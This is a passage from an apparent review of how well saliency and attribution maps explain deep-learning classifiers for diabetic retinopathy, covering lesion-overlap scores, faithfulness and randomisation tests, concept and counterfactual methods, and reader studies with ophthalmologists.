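The Explainability Consistency Score (ECS) is the share of the most important lesion cells that the heatmap also ranks at the top. E₁₅ is the set of 15 cells with the most weighted lesion pixels, H₁₅ is the set of 15 cells with the highest heatmap totals, and n is the number of cells that contain any lesion. Picking 15 cells at random would give a score of about 0.15.

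The best combination was VGG16 with Grad-CAM, which scored 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.55), and the worst scored 0.21. All thirty combinations did significantly better than random maps. Because the team had chosen the Grad-CAM layer by its score on 54 of the photographs, they checked the best combination on the other 27. It scored 0.48 there, so the choice of layer had not inflated the result by much. Scores varied widely between photographs. In the two best, 11 of the 15 cells matched, while in one of the worst the map gave no weight to a large bleed.

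A match rate of about half is modest, since a match shows only that the highlight and the lesion share a square more than a millimetre wide. But some mismatches may not be mistakes. IDRiD has no outlines for beaded veins or new vessels, so a map that correctly highlights them would score lower.

For microaneurysms, the best combination was ResNet50 with guided backpropagation, at 0.42. For soft exudates, it was ResNet50 with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the photograph, at only 0.29. A developer who chooses a method by its overall score could therefore pick the wrong one for early disease. Only one of the 54 photographs was grade 1, so almost all the microaneurysms in this test came from eyes with more advanced DR.

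*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 attribution methods and variants on the same 81 photographs, using the networks ResNet50 and InceptionV3. It also covered a second disease, neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal vessels leak fluid into or under the retina. Clinicians look for this fluid on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. An ophthalmologist outlined the fluid on the 52 scans used in the comparison.

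Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad agreed best with the outlines in DR, with no significant difference between them. Guided backpropagation was also among the best in macular degeneration, where six other methods did about as well. Grad-CAM was not tested, so this ranking does not contradict that of Van Craenendonck and colleagues, who also found guided backpropagation the best choice for ResNet50.

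The near-tie between guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad for the top score in DR is misleading. Guided backpropagation almost always highlighted lesions, whereas SmoothGrad often highlighted vessels and captured fewer lesions. Ayhan and colleagues attribute the similar scores partly to their own processing. Because the raw maps were too sparse to read, the team enlarged the highlights by the amount that gave the best agreement with the outlines, measured with a version of the Dice coefficient. That amount suited large lesions but made the highlights around microaneurysms too big, which lowered a method's score for highlighting them. The results are also best cases, because the team tuned the enlargement separately for each method and network on the same outlines that it used for scoring.

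Ayhan and colleagues trained five networks of each design. In one photograph, all five ResNet50 networks correctly detected DR, but their maps differed. Only two maps marked a soft exudate, and in the same area the fifth network's map marked a microaneurysm but none of the haemorrhages. A clinician who saw only one of these maps would not know that an equally accurate network could have produced a different one. When the five maps were averaged, the resulting map showed more of the lesions.

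Even the averaged maps left very large haemorrhages almost blank. One reason may be that the networks only had to detect whether DR was present, and a few small lesions are enough for that. In macular degeneration, the maps tended to trace the edge of a large pocket of fluid and leave its interior empty. They also highlighted the fovea, which the ophthalmologist had not outlined. Low agreement can therefore mean that the network needs only part of the area the expert marked, or that it responds to something outside it.

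### The evidence map's precision

Djoumessi and colleagues scored boxes instead of pixels or grid cells. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs from the team's own test set, 20 of grade 1 and 45 of grade 2, and the team counted how many of the AI's boxes contained a marked lesion. They repeated the count on five public datasets that already had lesion annotations. For comparison, they also drew boxes from guided backpropagation maps of a ResNet-50. The table's last column gives the share of photographs in each complete dataset that the ResNet-50 correctly classified as DR or no DR.

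| Dataset | Precision: evidence map (sparse BagNet) | Precision: guided backpropagation (ResNet-50) | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 0.941 | 0.656 | 91.4% |
| IDRiD (India) | 0.804 | 0.140 | 88.2% |
| E-Ophtha (France) | 0.656 | 0.030 | 93.3% |
| FGA-DR (United Arab Emirates) | 0.872 | 0.336 | 76.3% |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland) | 0.881 | 0.000 | 74.2% |
| DDR (China) | 0.965 | 0.249 | 88.7% |

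The evidence map has high precision and keeps most of that precision on photographs from other countries and cameras. Its lowest score, on E-Ophtha, is probably an underestimate because that dataset annotates only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box on a haemorrhage counts as a false positive.

The abstract gives a different figure for the team's own photographs, 0.960, with a confidence interval from 0.941 to 0.976. The paper uses 0.941 when it compares the two maps and does not explain the discrepancy. Someone may have copied the lower end of the interval into the table by mistake. Or the two counts may have used different numbers of boxes per image, as the team also plotted precision against the number of patches. Neither explanation would change the gap between the evidence map and guided backpropagation much.

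The gap is harder to interpret because the maps come from different networks. The BagNet scores small patches separately, unlike the ResNet-50, so part of the difference may come from what the networks respond to. Isolating the effect of the map would have required running guided backpropagation on the BagNet as well. The ResNet-50 classified 93.3% of the E-Ophtha photographs correctly, although only 3% of its boxes there contained a marked lesion. Either it relied on something outside the annotations or guided backpropagation highlighted the wrong places, and a precision score cannot distinguish the two.

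The guided backpropagation scores also look too low. Ayhan and colleagues, some of whom later worked on the BagNet study, found that the method's highlights nearly always fell on lesions in IDRiD, but only 14% of its boxes on that dataset did here. Ayhan's team averaged five networks and enlarged the highlights, which may account for some of the difference. The score of zero on DIARETDB1 is even more surprising, because randomly placing up to twelve boxes on each of 84 diseased eyes should have hit at least a few lesions. A result below chance suggests a systematic cause, such as highlights clustering on the optic disc or the edge of the photograph, or maps misaligned with the annotations. The evidence map's precision is therefore better established than the size of its lead.

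Djoumessi and colleagues chose not to measure recall. They argue that they had not trained the model to find lesions, and that a clinician can use its support without seeing every lesion marked. This is reasonable for deciding whether any DR is present, because one real microaneurysm is enough. It is less convincing for severity, where the count matters. Grade 3 can depend on more than 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant, which cannot be shown with at most twelve boxes.

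### Mild disease and single microaneurysms

In eyes with mild DR, about 22% of the evidence map's boxes did not fall on a lesion (precision 0.783), compared with 3% in eyes with moderate DR (precision 0.970). This is partly because eyes with mild disease have fewer lesions to hit. Djoumessi and colleagues call the differences minor, but they matter to a clinician because a mild grade can rest on a single microaneurysm.

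The overall figure mostly reflects moderate disease. If 0.960 is the share of all boxes that hit a lesion, only about 5% of the boxes were on mild eyes, since 0.05 × 0.783 + 0.95 × 0.970 is about 0.96. If the overall figure is 0.941, that share rises to about 16%. A simple average over the 65 photographs would give 0.912, which matches neither published number. The 45 moderate photographs had at most 540 boxes, so at a 5% share, the estimate for mild disease may be based on 30 boxes or fewer.

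*A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* (2025), a comparison of attribution maps from China, shows that recall can be fairly high in mild disease while precision is very low. The researchers trained 16 networks on photographs from six hospitals, each photograph annotated by at least two ophthalmologists. They treated the strongest tenth of each map as highlighted and averaged the results over five attribution methods. VGG19 did best in mild DR, with a recall of 0.511 and a Dice coefficient of 0.0248. Highlighting a random tenth of the image would give a recall of about 0.1, so the maps contained some information about where the lesions were.

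The two scores together give a rough estimate of precision. A tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 5,018 pixels. The scores imply that lesions covered about 125 pixels, 64 of them in the highlighted area, so about 1.3% of the highlighted pixels belonged to a lesion. In proliferative DR, the best network's recall was lower, at 0.277, but its Dice coefficient was 0.130, which gives a precision of about 8.5% by the same calculation. Severe disease fills more of the retina, so a fixed tenth of the image covers a smaller share of the lesions but contains less healthy tissue.

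This study did measure overlap, but only on five photographs per grade, which the researchers chose for their clear diagnostic features and low noise. The results therefore tell us more about how the scores behave than about how often a clinician would find a lesion under a highlight in ordinary screening. The results match Van Craenendonck and colleagues' finding that VGG networks produce maps closer to the experts' outlines than most other designs do.

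Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, used the most lenient rule, counting any contact with a lesion. They inspected Grad-CAM and integrated gradients maps for the whole IDRiD grading test set by hand and noted whether each map highlighted at least one lesion of a given type. Grad-CAM highlighted a microaneurysm in four of the five eyes with mild retinopathy, and integrated gradients in three. But the classifier graded all five eyes wrongly, and the maps most often highlighted the optic disc and the macula in these eyes.

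In proliferative DR, both methods highlighted haemorrhages in 12 of 13 eyes. This test was easy to pass, because such eyes usually have many lesions and the maps only had to touch one. Biswas and colleagues also built an automatic version, which counts contact if the strongest part of the map shares even one pixel with a lesion outline. In the example they use to explain it, two overlaps that would both count as contact had an intersection over union (the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either region) of only 0.0052 and 0.0188.

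They also found a real case of the dust speck from the earlier example. Most of the photographs had a spot in the same position, which the researchers attribute to dust or a smudge on the camera lens. The maps highlighted this spot in the example photographs of every grade except mild, especially with integrated gradients. An ophthalmologist might recognise such a spot after seeing it in the same place in several patients.

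The difficulty persists in newer kinds of network. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, adapted three foundation models, networks that developers first train on very large general image collections and then adjust to a particular task. They scored the maps of one, DINOv2, on 49 IDRiD photographs it had correctly classified as DR. They used both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient instead of an average gradient.

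The mean Dice coefficient was about 0.13 for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM when the researchers pooled all lesion types. The strongest point of the map lay on a lesion in 6 of the 49 photographs with Grad-CAM and in 8 with HiResCAM. It lay on a microaneurysm in none with Grad-CAM and in one with HiResCAM. These figures cover all 49 photographs, so the low agreement does not come from the choice of the three high-confidence cases that the researchers used to illustrate the maps.

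Still, microaneurysms were very hard to hit in this test. Verma and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, which left microaneurysms between less than one pixel and about four pixels wide. Each cell of the map is 14 pixels wide, so whether the peak lands exactly on a microaneurysm is largely luck. The result is a good reason to distrust a sharp-looking peak on this kind of map, but it does not show that foundation models are worse than older networks at finding microaneurysms. The Dice value of 0.13 cannot be compared with the 0.51 for Grad-CAM on VGG16 because the two scores follow different rules.

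### When the experts disagree

All of these scores use the experts' marks as the ground truth, although experts differ over which dots are lesions. Djoumessi and colleagues measured agreement among the three ophthalmologists who annotated their photographs, all co-authors with 5 to 14 years of experience. They calculated the Dice coefficient for each pair of ophthalmologists on patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so that small differences in position would not count as disagreement. They concluded from the results that marking every DR lesion in a photograph is challenging.

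Such disagreement can change a precision score substantially, depending on how researchers combine the marks. Suppose each of three annotators independently finds 70% of the real lesions. Together they mark 97% of them, but only 34% are marked by all three. A box on a faint microaneurysm will usually count as correct if one annotator's mark is enough, but as an error if all three must agree. For their main result, Djoumessi and colleagues merged the three sets of marks, which favours the map. They also scored the boxes against each annotator separately and against the lesions that all three had marked.

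Incomplete annotations, by contrast, make a map look worse than it is. Ayhan and colleagues found highlights on two haemorrhages that the IDRiD specialists had not outlined, and they suspect the outlines are incomplete in heavily diseased eyes. They did not test how much their scores would change with different annotators.

The labels for whole photographs can also be wrong. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the BagNet had confidently classified as DR although the reference label was "no DR". Some boxes contained ambiguous lesions unrelated to DR, but most contained changes typical of DR, such as microaneurysms or exudates. According to the paper, these were too few or too slight for a clinical diagnosis. However, microaneurysms alone are enough for grade 1 DR on the international scale, so some of these photographs may have been correctly highlighted but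 mislabelled.

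## Does a highlight in the right place show why the AI decided?

Overlap with lesion outlines measures only how plausible an explanation map is. Faithfulness is how far the map reflects what the model used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes how a map can have one quality without the other. A map may highlight a lesion even though altering that lesion hardly changes the prediction, or it may correctly show that the model relies on a feature unrelated to the disease. The table gives retinal examples.

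| | The classifier used the highlighted spot (faithful) | The classifier used something else (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| **The spot is a lesion (plausible)** | The patch covers a microaneurysm, and erasing the microaneurysm lowers the DR score | The patch covers a microaneurysm, but the score came from a dust speck elsewhere |
| **The spot is not a lesion (implausible)** | The patch covers a dust speck, and erasing the speck lowers the DR score | The patch covers a bend in a vessel, but the score came from a microaneurysm elsewhere |

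The ophthalmologist can tell from the photograph whether a highlighted microaneurysm is really there, but not whether the classifier used it. If the classifier didn't use it, the highlight may do this patient no harm, since he does have a microaneurysm, but it gives her a false reason to trust the same AI with the next photograph.

### Erasing the highlighted area

The most direct check is to erase the highlighted area and run the classifier again. In a deletion test, a program hides the highest-ranked patch, records the output, then repeats this with each next patch. Earlier patches must stay hidden because, if either of two microaneurysms is enough for the grade, hiding only one won't change it. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly.

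*Soft-CAM* (2025) reports such a test on fundus photographs and OCT scans, hiding the 30 highest-ranked patches and scoring each method by the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. For a ResNet on fundus photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.887 and guided backpropagation 0.899. On OCT scans the order reversed, with 0.815 for Grad-CAM and 0.793 for guided backpropagation. Maps that are part of the network's own calculation did better than either, but they are the method the paper proposes. The gaps between the attribution methods are small, and a ranking from one kind of image doesn't carry over to another.

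The removed pixels also have to be replaced with something. A black square, like a black baseline, resembles a lesion, so it may raise the DR score. Filling with the local average colour would remove a microaneurysm, but inside a large haemorrhage that average is the colour of blood, so the lesion would still be visible. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared several ways of altering the image and found that the choice can change which map ranks as most faithful.

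### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when those weights are gone.

They did this in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back, which took 17 stages for an Inception v3 network trained on everyday photographs. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. Second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so there is no real link between image and label for a map to explain.

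Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, however much of the network the team randomised. Even for the network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in one test photograph stayed visible after many stages of randomization. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map still shows the image even when the gradients are noise, and a display that ignores the signs would hide the breakdown.

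Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without training or a classifier. The output looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. To explain why, the researchers analyzed a tiny network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to ReLUs that are on. In an even area, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. At a border, some are on and others off, so the sum differs and the border appears in the map, even if the filter weights are random.

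Vessels form some of the strongest edges in a fundus photograph because they are long dark lines on a lighter background. The rim of the optic disc, the border of the photograph and the outlines of many lesions are also strong edges. A map that only traced edges would therefore highlight both vessels and lesions, and a clinician could easily mistake it for a record of the medical evidence behind the AI's decision.

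Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests, yet it was among the best methods at matching lesion outlines on ResNet50. A developer who picks a method by its overlap score could therefore end up with one that depends little on what the network learned. But the highlights that Ayhan and colleagues got from it nearly always fell on lesions. A pure edge detector would have marked vessels all the time, so the maps probably reflected some of what the retinal networks had learned.

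### Repeats and objections

Adebayo and colleagues used no retinal images, and few studies seem to have repeated their tests on any. Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map*, ran both tests on OCT scans and OCT angiography, which shows blood flow. Their map shows the changes made to a scan by a generator, a second network that learns to alter the scan until the classifier no longer labels the DR as referable.

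The team made 12 damaged versions of the classifier, 11 with random weights and one trained on shuffled labels. They could test only three, because the other nine gave the same answer for every scan and the generator must be trained on examples of both answers. The maps correlated weakly with the originals (rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.22) for the version trained on shuffled labels and the one with random weights in the layers nearest the output. Zang and colleagues also describe the differences as large and clear for the version with random weights only in the earliest layers, but this seems overstated because the correlation with the original was 0.82 in the OCT half of the map. That high correlation doesn't necessarily mean the map failed, since a partly damaged classifier may still use some of the same features.

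Their other experiment is more convincing because they knew what the classifier had used, which nobody knows for an ordinary photograph. They added five rectangles to every scan with referable DR and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier reached 100% accuracy, and the map highlighted only the rectangles.

In one eye with referable DR, the map of the normal classifier left visible microaneurysms unmarked, and Zang and colleagues concluded that the classifier did not use them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the generator learns to make only the changes needed to change the classifier's answer. If removing fluid is enough, the generator can leave the microaneurysms in place even if they contributed to the decision. When the team trained a different classifier on OCT images alone, the generator did alter bright spots of the kind they had identified as microaneurysms.

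*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the randomisation tests, showing that their outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a map has little else to mark, whether or not the network has learned anything. So the study used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer either method. A fundus photograph is probably more like the two-object pictures than the single-digit ones, because it always contains vessels and a disc as well as any lesions.

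*Signal or noise?* repeated the weight test on electrocardiograms and found an intermediate result. For every method, the correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. But maps from guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and plain gradients always kept some correlation, although plain gradients had passed the test in the original study.

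Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the trained network. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) calls a pass "a weak guarantee". A failure is more informative. When the researchers in that study randomised the network's last block, the predicted class changed in between a third and two thirds of the images. Maps from one method, LeGrad, still correlated above 0.93 with the originals, so they could not have been explaining the new predictions.

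### What does it mean when a map lights up the vessels?

Highlighted vessels are hard to interpret because vessels are strong edges that also carry medical information. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 people to predict risk factors that doctors do not normally read from the retina (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*). The networks predicted age with an average error of 3.26 years and sex with an AUC of 0.97.

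The team generated 100 maps for each prediction to see which parts of the eye mattered. Three ophthalmologists viewed the maps in shuffled order and noted which features each map highlighted, without knowing which prediction it was meant to explain. In the table, R² is the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, and HbA1c is a blood test for average blood sugar over recent months.

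| Prediction | Performance | Vessels highlighted | Optic disc highlighted | Nonspecific features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² 0.74 | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic blood pressure | R² 0.36 | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | R² 0.32 | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| HbA1c | R² 0.09 | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Body mass index | R² 0.13 | 1% | 6% | 99% |

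The blinding makes these percentages more credible than the usual handful of chosen examples. The ophthalmologists also ticked "vessels" for only one of the body mass index maps, so they were not ticking it by default.

The maps don't show which property of the vessels the networks used. Poplin and colleagues mention width, branching and twistedness as features that may reflect the health of the circulation. Colour or the ratio of arteries to veins might matter too. The sharpness of the vessel edges could also help to predict age, because the lens of the eye grows cloudier with age and blurs the photograph. A map would then highlight the vessels although the network was in effect measuring the lens. Vessels are highlighted in more than 90% of the maps for age, smoking and systolic pressure, so location alone cannot explain how the networks made three different predictions.

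The two blood pressure rows are also a reason for caution. Systolic and diastolic pressure are closely related, and the networks predicted them about equally well, but the ophthalmologists saw vessels in 98% of the systolic maps and 29% of the diastolic ones. The two predictions might draw on different evidence, but it seems at least as likely that separately trained networks happened to settle on different regions, as Ayhan and colleagues saw with DR. The HbA1c maps linked blood sugar to vessels, which looks medically sensible, but the prediction accounted for only 9% of the variation, so there was little success to explain.

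More seriously, the maps came from different networks than the predictions. The accurate predictions were averages over ten large Inception-v3 networks. For the maps, the team trained smaller, less powerful networks with soft attention, which learns how much weight to give each region. Even if the maps are faithful to the small networks, they do not show how the large ones estimated age.

Removing the vessel information is a better test of whether a model uses it. Li and Tao gave their classifier an outline of the vessels and measured how much the outline contributed to performance. Such an experiment can show that vessel outlines help on average, but not that they mattered for a particular patient. For individual patients, Li and Tao offer only Grad-CAM, which they say gives "partial transparency".

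In glaucoma, maps often highlight areas that clinicians don't expect. Clinicians judge the disease partly by how much of the optic disc is taken up by the cup, its central hollow. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues trained 20 networks and applied nine attribution methods to them in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023). The most influential areas tended to be the background and the sides of the disc nearest the nose and the temple, which generally did not agree with medical criteria. Comparing maps with clinical criteria cannot show whether the networks found signs that clinicians don't use, the networks picked up something irrelevant, or the maps are wrong.

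### Testing for a concept

Two other methods go beyond the question of where. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept chosen by a person affects the network's answer. To test for microaneurysms, a researcher collects photographs that contain them and others that do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, v, stands for "more microaneurysm" inside the network. For each photograph x, the program computes

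S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations for x, h is the rest of the network up to the score for one grade, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "more microaneurysm" raises the score. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6). Then S(x) is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and the photograph counts as positive. The TCAV score for "mild DR" is the share of mild photographs that count as positive. The researcher repeats the procedure with random sets of photographs to check that the score is not a fluke.

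Kim's team tried this method on a network that grades DR. For mild disease, microaneurysms scored high, but so did lesions more typical of moderate disease, which was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild eyes as moderate. A heatmap could not have shown this so directly, because one red patch can cover both kinds of lesion. The method could also address the question Poplin's maps leave open, if someone collected photographs with narrow and wide arteries and tested for width.

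The result depends on the quality of the example photographs. If the ones with microaneurysms also came from a different camera than the others, v would partly represent the camera. TCAV also describes a whole grade rather than one patient, and it counts how often a concept raises the score without measuring by how much. It doesn't directly help an ophthalmologist decide about the man with the red patch, though it might help a developer or a regulator.

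### Changing the photograph until the answer flips

A counterfactual image does apply to a single patient. It shows how the photograph would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. In 2022, Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, searched for the image x̃ that makes a chosen answer k as probable as possible while staying close to the original x₀:

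x̃ = argmax log p(k | x), subject to ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the total change, and p determines how the change spreads. A p of 1.5 concentrates the change in fewer places and makes it look cartoonish, while a p of 4 spreads it out and looks more natural. For one eye that the classifier classified as diseased with a confidence of 0.95, confidence in "healthy" rose to 0.74 with the smallest budget and 1.00 with the largest.

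With an ordinary network, this search produces changes that mean little to a person, because tiny alterations can flip the network's answer. Boreiko and colleagues' ordinary network withstood deliberate small alterations in only 15.2% of test images. A second network, trained to resist such alterations, withstood them in 66.6%, but its accuracy was 78.4% instead of 89.5%. Averaging the two networks' probabilities raised accuracy to 89.7% and gave readable counterfactuals. The average can be close to 1 only if both probabilities are, so the change has to be large enough to raise the resistant network's probability too.

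The search smoothed over lesions and exudates when the target was "healthy" and added new ones when the target was "DR". It left an artefact near the optic nerve unchanged, which suggests that the classifier did not use it. These findings are useful because they come from the classifier's behaviour, without a separate generator that might obscure it.

But the search often hid lesions by painting vessels over them. This shows that the classifier accepts a vessel-like texture as healthy. Haemorrhages don't turn into vessels when they heal, so a clinician who took the resulting image as a picture of the patient's eye without DR would be misled.

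The experiment also provides little evidence about early disease. Boreiko and colleagues left out mild DR because it makes both networks and clinicians uncertain, so it is unknown whether their method would remove a lone microaneurysm. The counterfactuals explain the averaged pair of networks, so a clinic that runs only the ordinary network could not use them to explain that network's decisions. Even for the pair, each image shows only one change that flips the answer, and a different change might also have flipped it.

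### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

Results like those of Adebayo and colleagues have contributed to a wider dispute over post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an opaque model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) sets out the critics' case and then answers it. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. She wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam added in 2021 that knowing how a model reached an answer does not show that the answer is true. On this view, a clinician deciding about one patient should not rely on a heatmap.

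Rudin's argument about equality is sound, but a statement can be far simpler than the network and still be exactly true, such as "Erasing this dot lowers the DR score from 0.8 to 0.3." Interpretable models also give incomplete explanations. The BagNet's evidence map, for instance, does not show what counted inside a patch. Grad-CAM maps change when someone destroys the network's weights, so critics go too far when they say, as Hatherley and colleagues report, that any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is a matter of chance. The critics' practical worry still holds, because a method that is faithful on average can fail for a particular patient without the clinician seeing it.

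Defenders of post hoc explanations argue that an explanation can help without replicating the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and colleagues still rely on those reasons. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. Hatherley and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, post hoc explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. In the other, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's answer alone.

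The prediction result is evidence that approximate explanations can be useful, which Rudin's argument does not rule out, but the defence needs a stronger claim. An explanation can improve a user's predictions about a model only if it contains some true information about that model, so the result does not support a map that would look the same for an untrained network. A map could improve radiologists' accuracy without such information, simply by drawing attention to lesions, whether or not the classifier used them.

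The comparison with human experts is weaker than it looks, because an ophthalmologist can ask a colleague who points to a microaneurysm what else he saw and whether he would change his mind if the dot were dust. Hatherley and colleagues concede a related point in a note, using the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when he really fears for his own role. The lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money would not change his decision. Similarly, a highlighted microaneurysm may justify the grade "mild DR" even though the classifier responded to a feature of the camera. The ophthalmologist would then be wrong to expect a different grade if the dot turned out to be dust.

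Hatherley and colleagues also accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on an irrelevant feature. They cite later work by Adebayo's group on features the user does not know about in advance. Zang's team had an easier case because they had planted the rectangles and knew where to look.

How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on how the ophthalmologist uses the red patch. If she uses it to find a dot that she then judges for herself, the patches only need to fall on lesions most of the time. If she takes it as a sign that the AI had a good reason for its grade, the map must be faithful, and a correct-looking location is no evidence that it is. Most screens don't distinguish between these uses, and a clinician can slip from the first to the second without noticing.

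## Do highlights make ophthalmologists more accurate or faster?

An ophthalmologist may use a highlight only to find a possible lesion, then judge the lesion herself. The highlight helps her if she detects more disease or finishes sooner with it than without it. Overlap scores and deletion tests don't measure either effect, because no clinician takes part in them. A reader study can measure both if it compares the right conditions.

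### Three conditions and one comparison

Suppose ophthalmologists grade 70% of photographs correctly on their own and 80% when they see the AI's grade and a map. The grade alone could account for all ten points of improvement. If they score 79% with the grade but no map, the map adds one point.

The choice of photographs and the order of conditions can bias this comparison. Readers who see the same photograph in every condition may remember it. If each condition has its own photographs, one set may be easier than another. And if every reader does the map condition last, any improvement from practice will look like an effect of the map.

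*The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis* addresses these problems by rotating readers through the conditions, though it studies infections of the cornea rather than the retina. Nine ophthalmologists at three levels of experience each read every image once, in random order. For each image, one reader at each level saw it unaided, another saw it with the AI's probabilities, and the third saw it with the probabilities and Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps. Every condition therefore had the same images and the same mix of experience.

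Even a clean comparison doesn't show why a map helped. The map may have led readers to lesions they would have missed, or only made them look at the photograph again. A fourth condition, with boxes in random places or a map from a scrambled network, could separate these explanations, but none of the retinal studies below included one.

### Ten readers and a heatmap

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) ran the three-arm experiment on 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. Five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and a retina fellow graded each photograph on the five-step scale. In the "grades only" condition, they saw a bar chart of the model's scores for the five grades. In the third condition, they also saw a heatmap computed with integrated gradients. The team compared the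 readers' grades with a reference that specialists had settled by adjudication.

The table shows how well the readers detected moderate or worse DR, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| AI's grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| AI's grades and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

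The AI's grades raised sensitivity by 8.1 points, and the heatmap added another 1.2. The heatmap's gain is small compared with the width of the intervals, so it could easily be chance. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases, grades with a heatmap were only as effective as grades alone.

They also report that sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. This is a fair description of the grades' effect, but less so of the heatmap's, because most people in a screening programme don't have the disease and a small loss of specificity affects many of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have moderate or worse DR. At the average rates in the table, unassisted readers would find about 79 of them and raise 31 false alarms. With the AI's grades, they would find about 88 and raise 35 false alarms. Adding the heatmap would bring this to about 89 found and 40 or 41 false alarms.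 The grades therefore help readers find about eight more patients, with four or five more false alarms, while the heatmap adds only one more patient and about five more false alarms. These are point estimates, so the true trade-off could be better or worse.

The results for exact grades are more worrying. Readers who saw grades plus heatmap were more accurate for patients with DR (P < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). The abstract doesn't name the comparison, which is presumably unassisted reading, so the gain can't be attributed to the heatmap alone. The grades are a less likely cause of the loss, since readers who saw only the grades were more accurate overall than unassisted readers. The loss also affected the larger group, since 70% of the photographs showed no DR, according to Ehsan Rahimy, one of the researchers, in Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy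 Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019).

Accuracy in healthy eyes could fall significantly while specificity hardly moved because the two measures count different errors. A reader who calls a healthy eye "mild" has given the wrong grade but has still correctly ruled out moderate disease, so accuracy falls but specificity does not. The heatmap therefore most likely led readers to see a microaneurysm or two in healthy eyes. This can easily happen, particularly if the program scales the colours so that every map has a bright spot.

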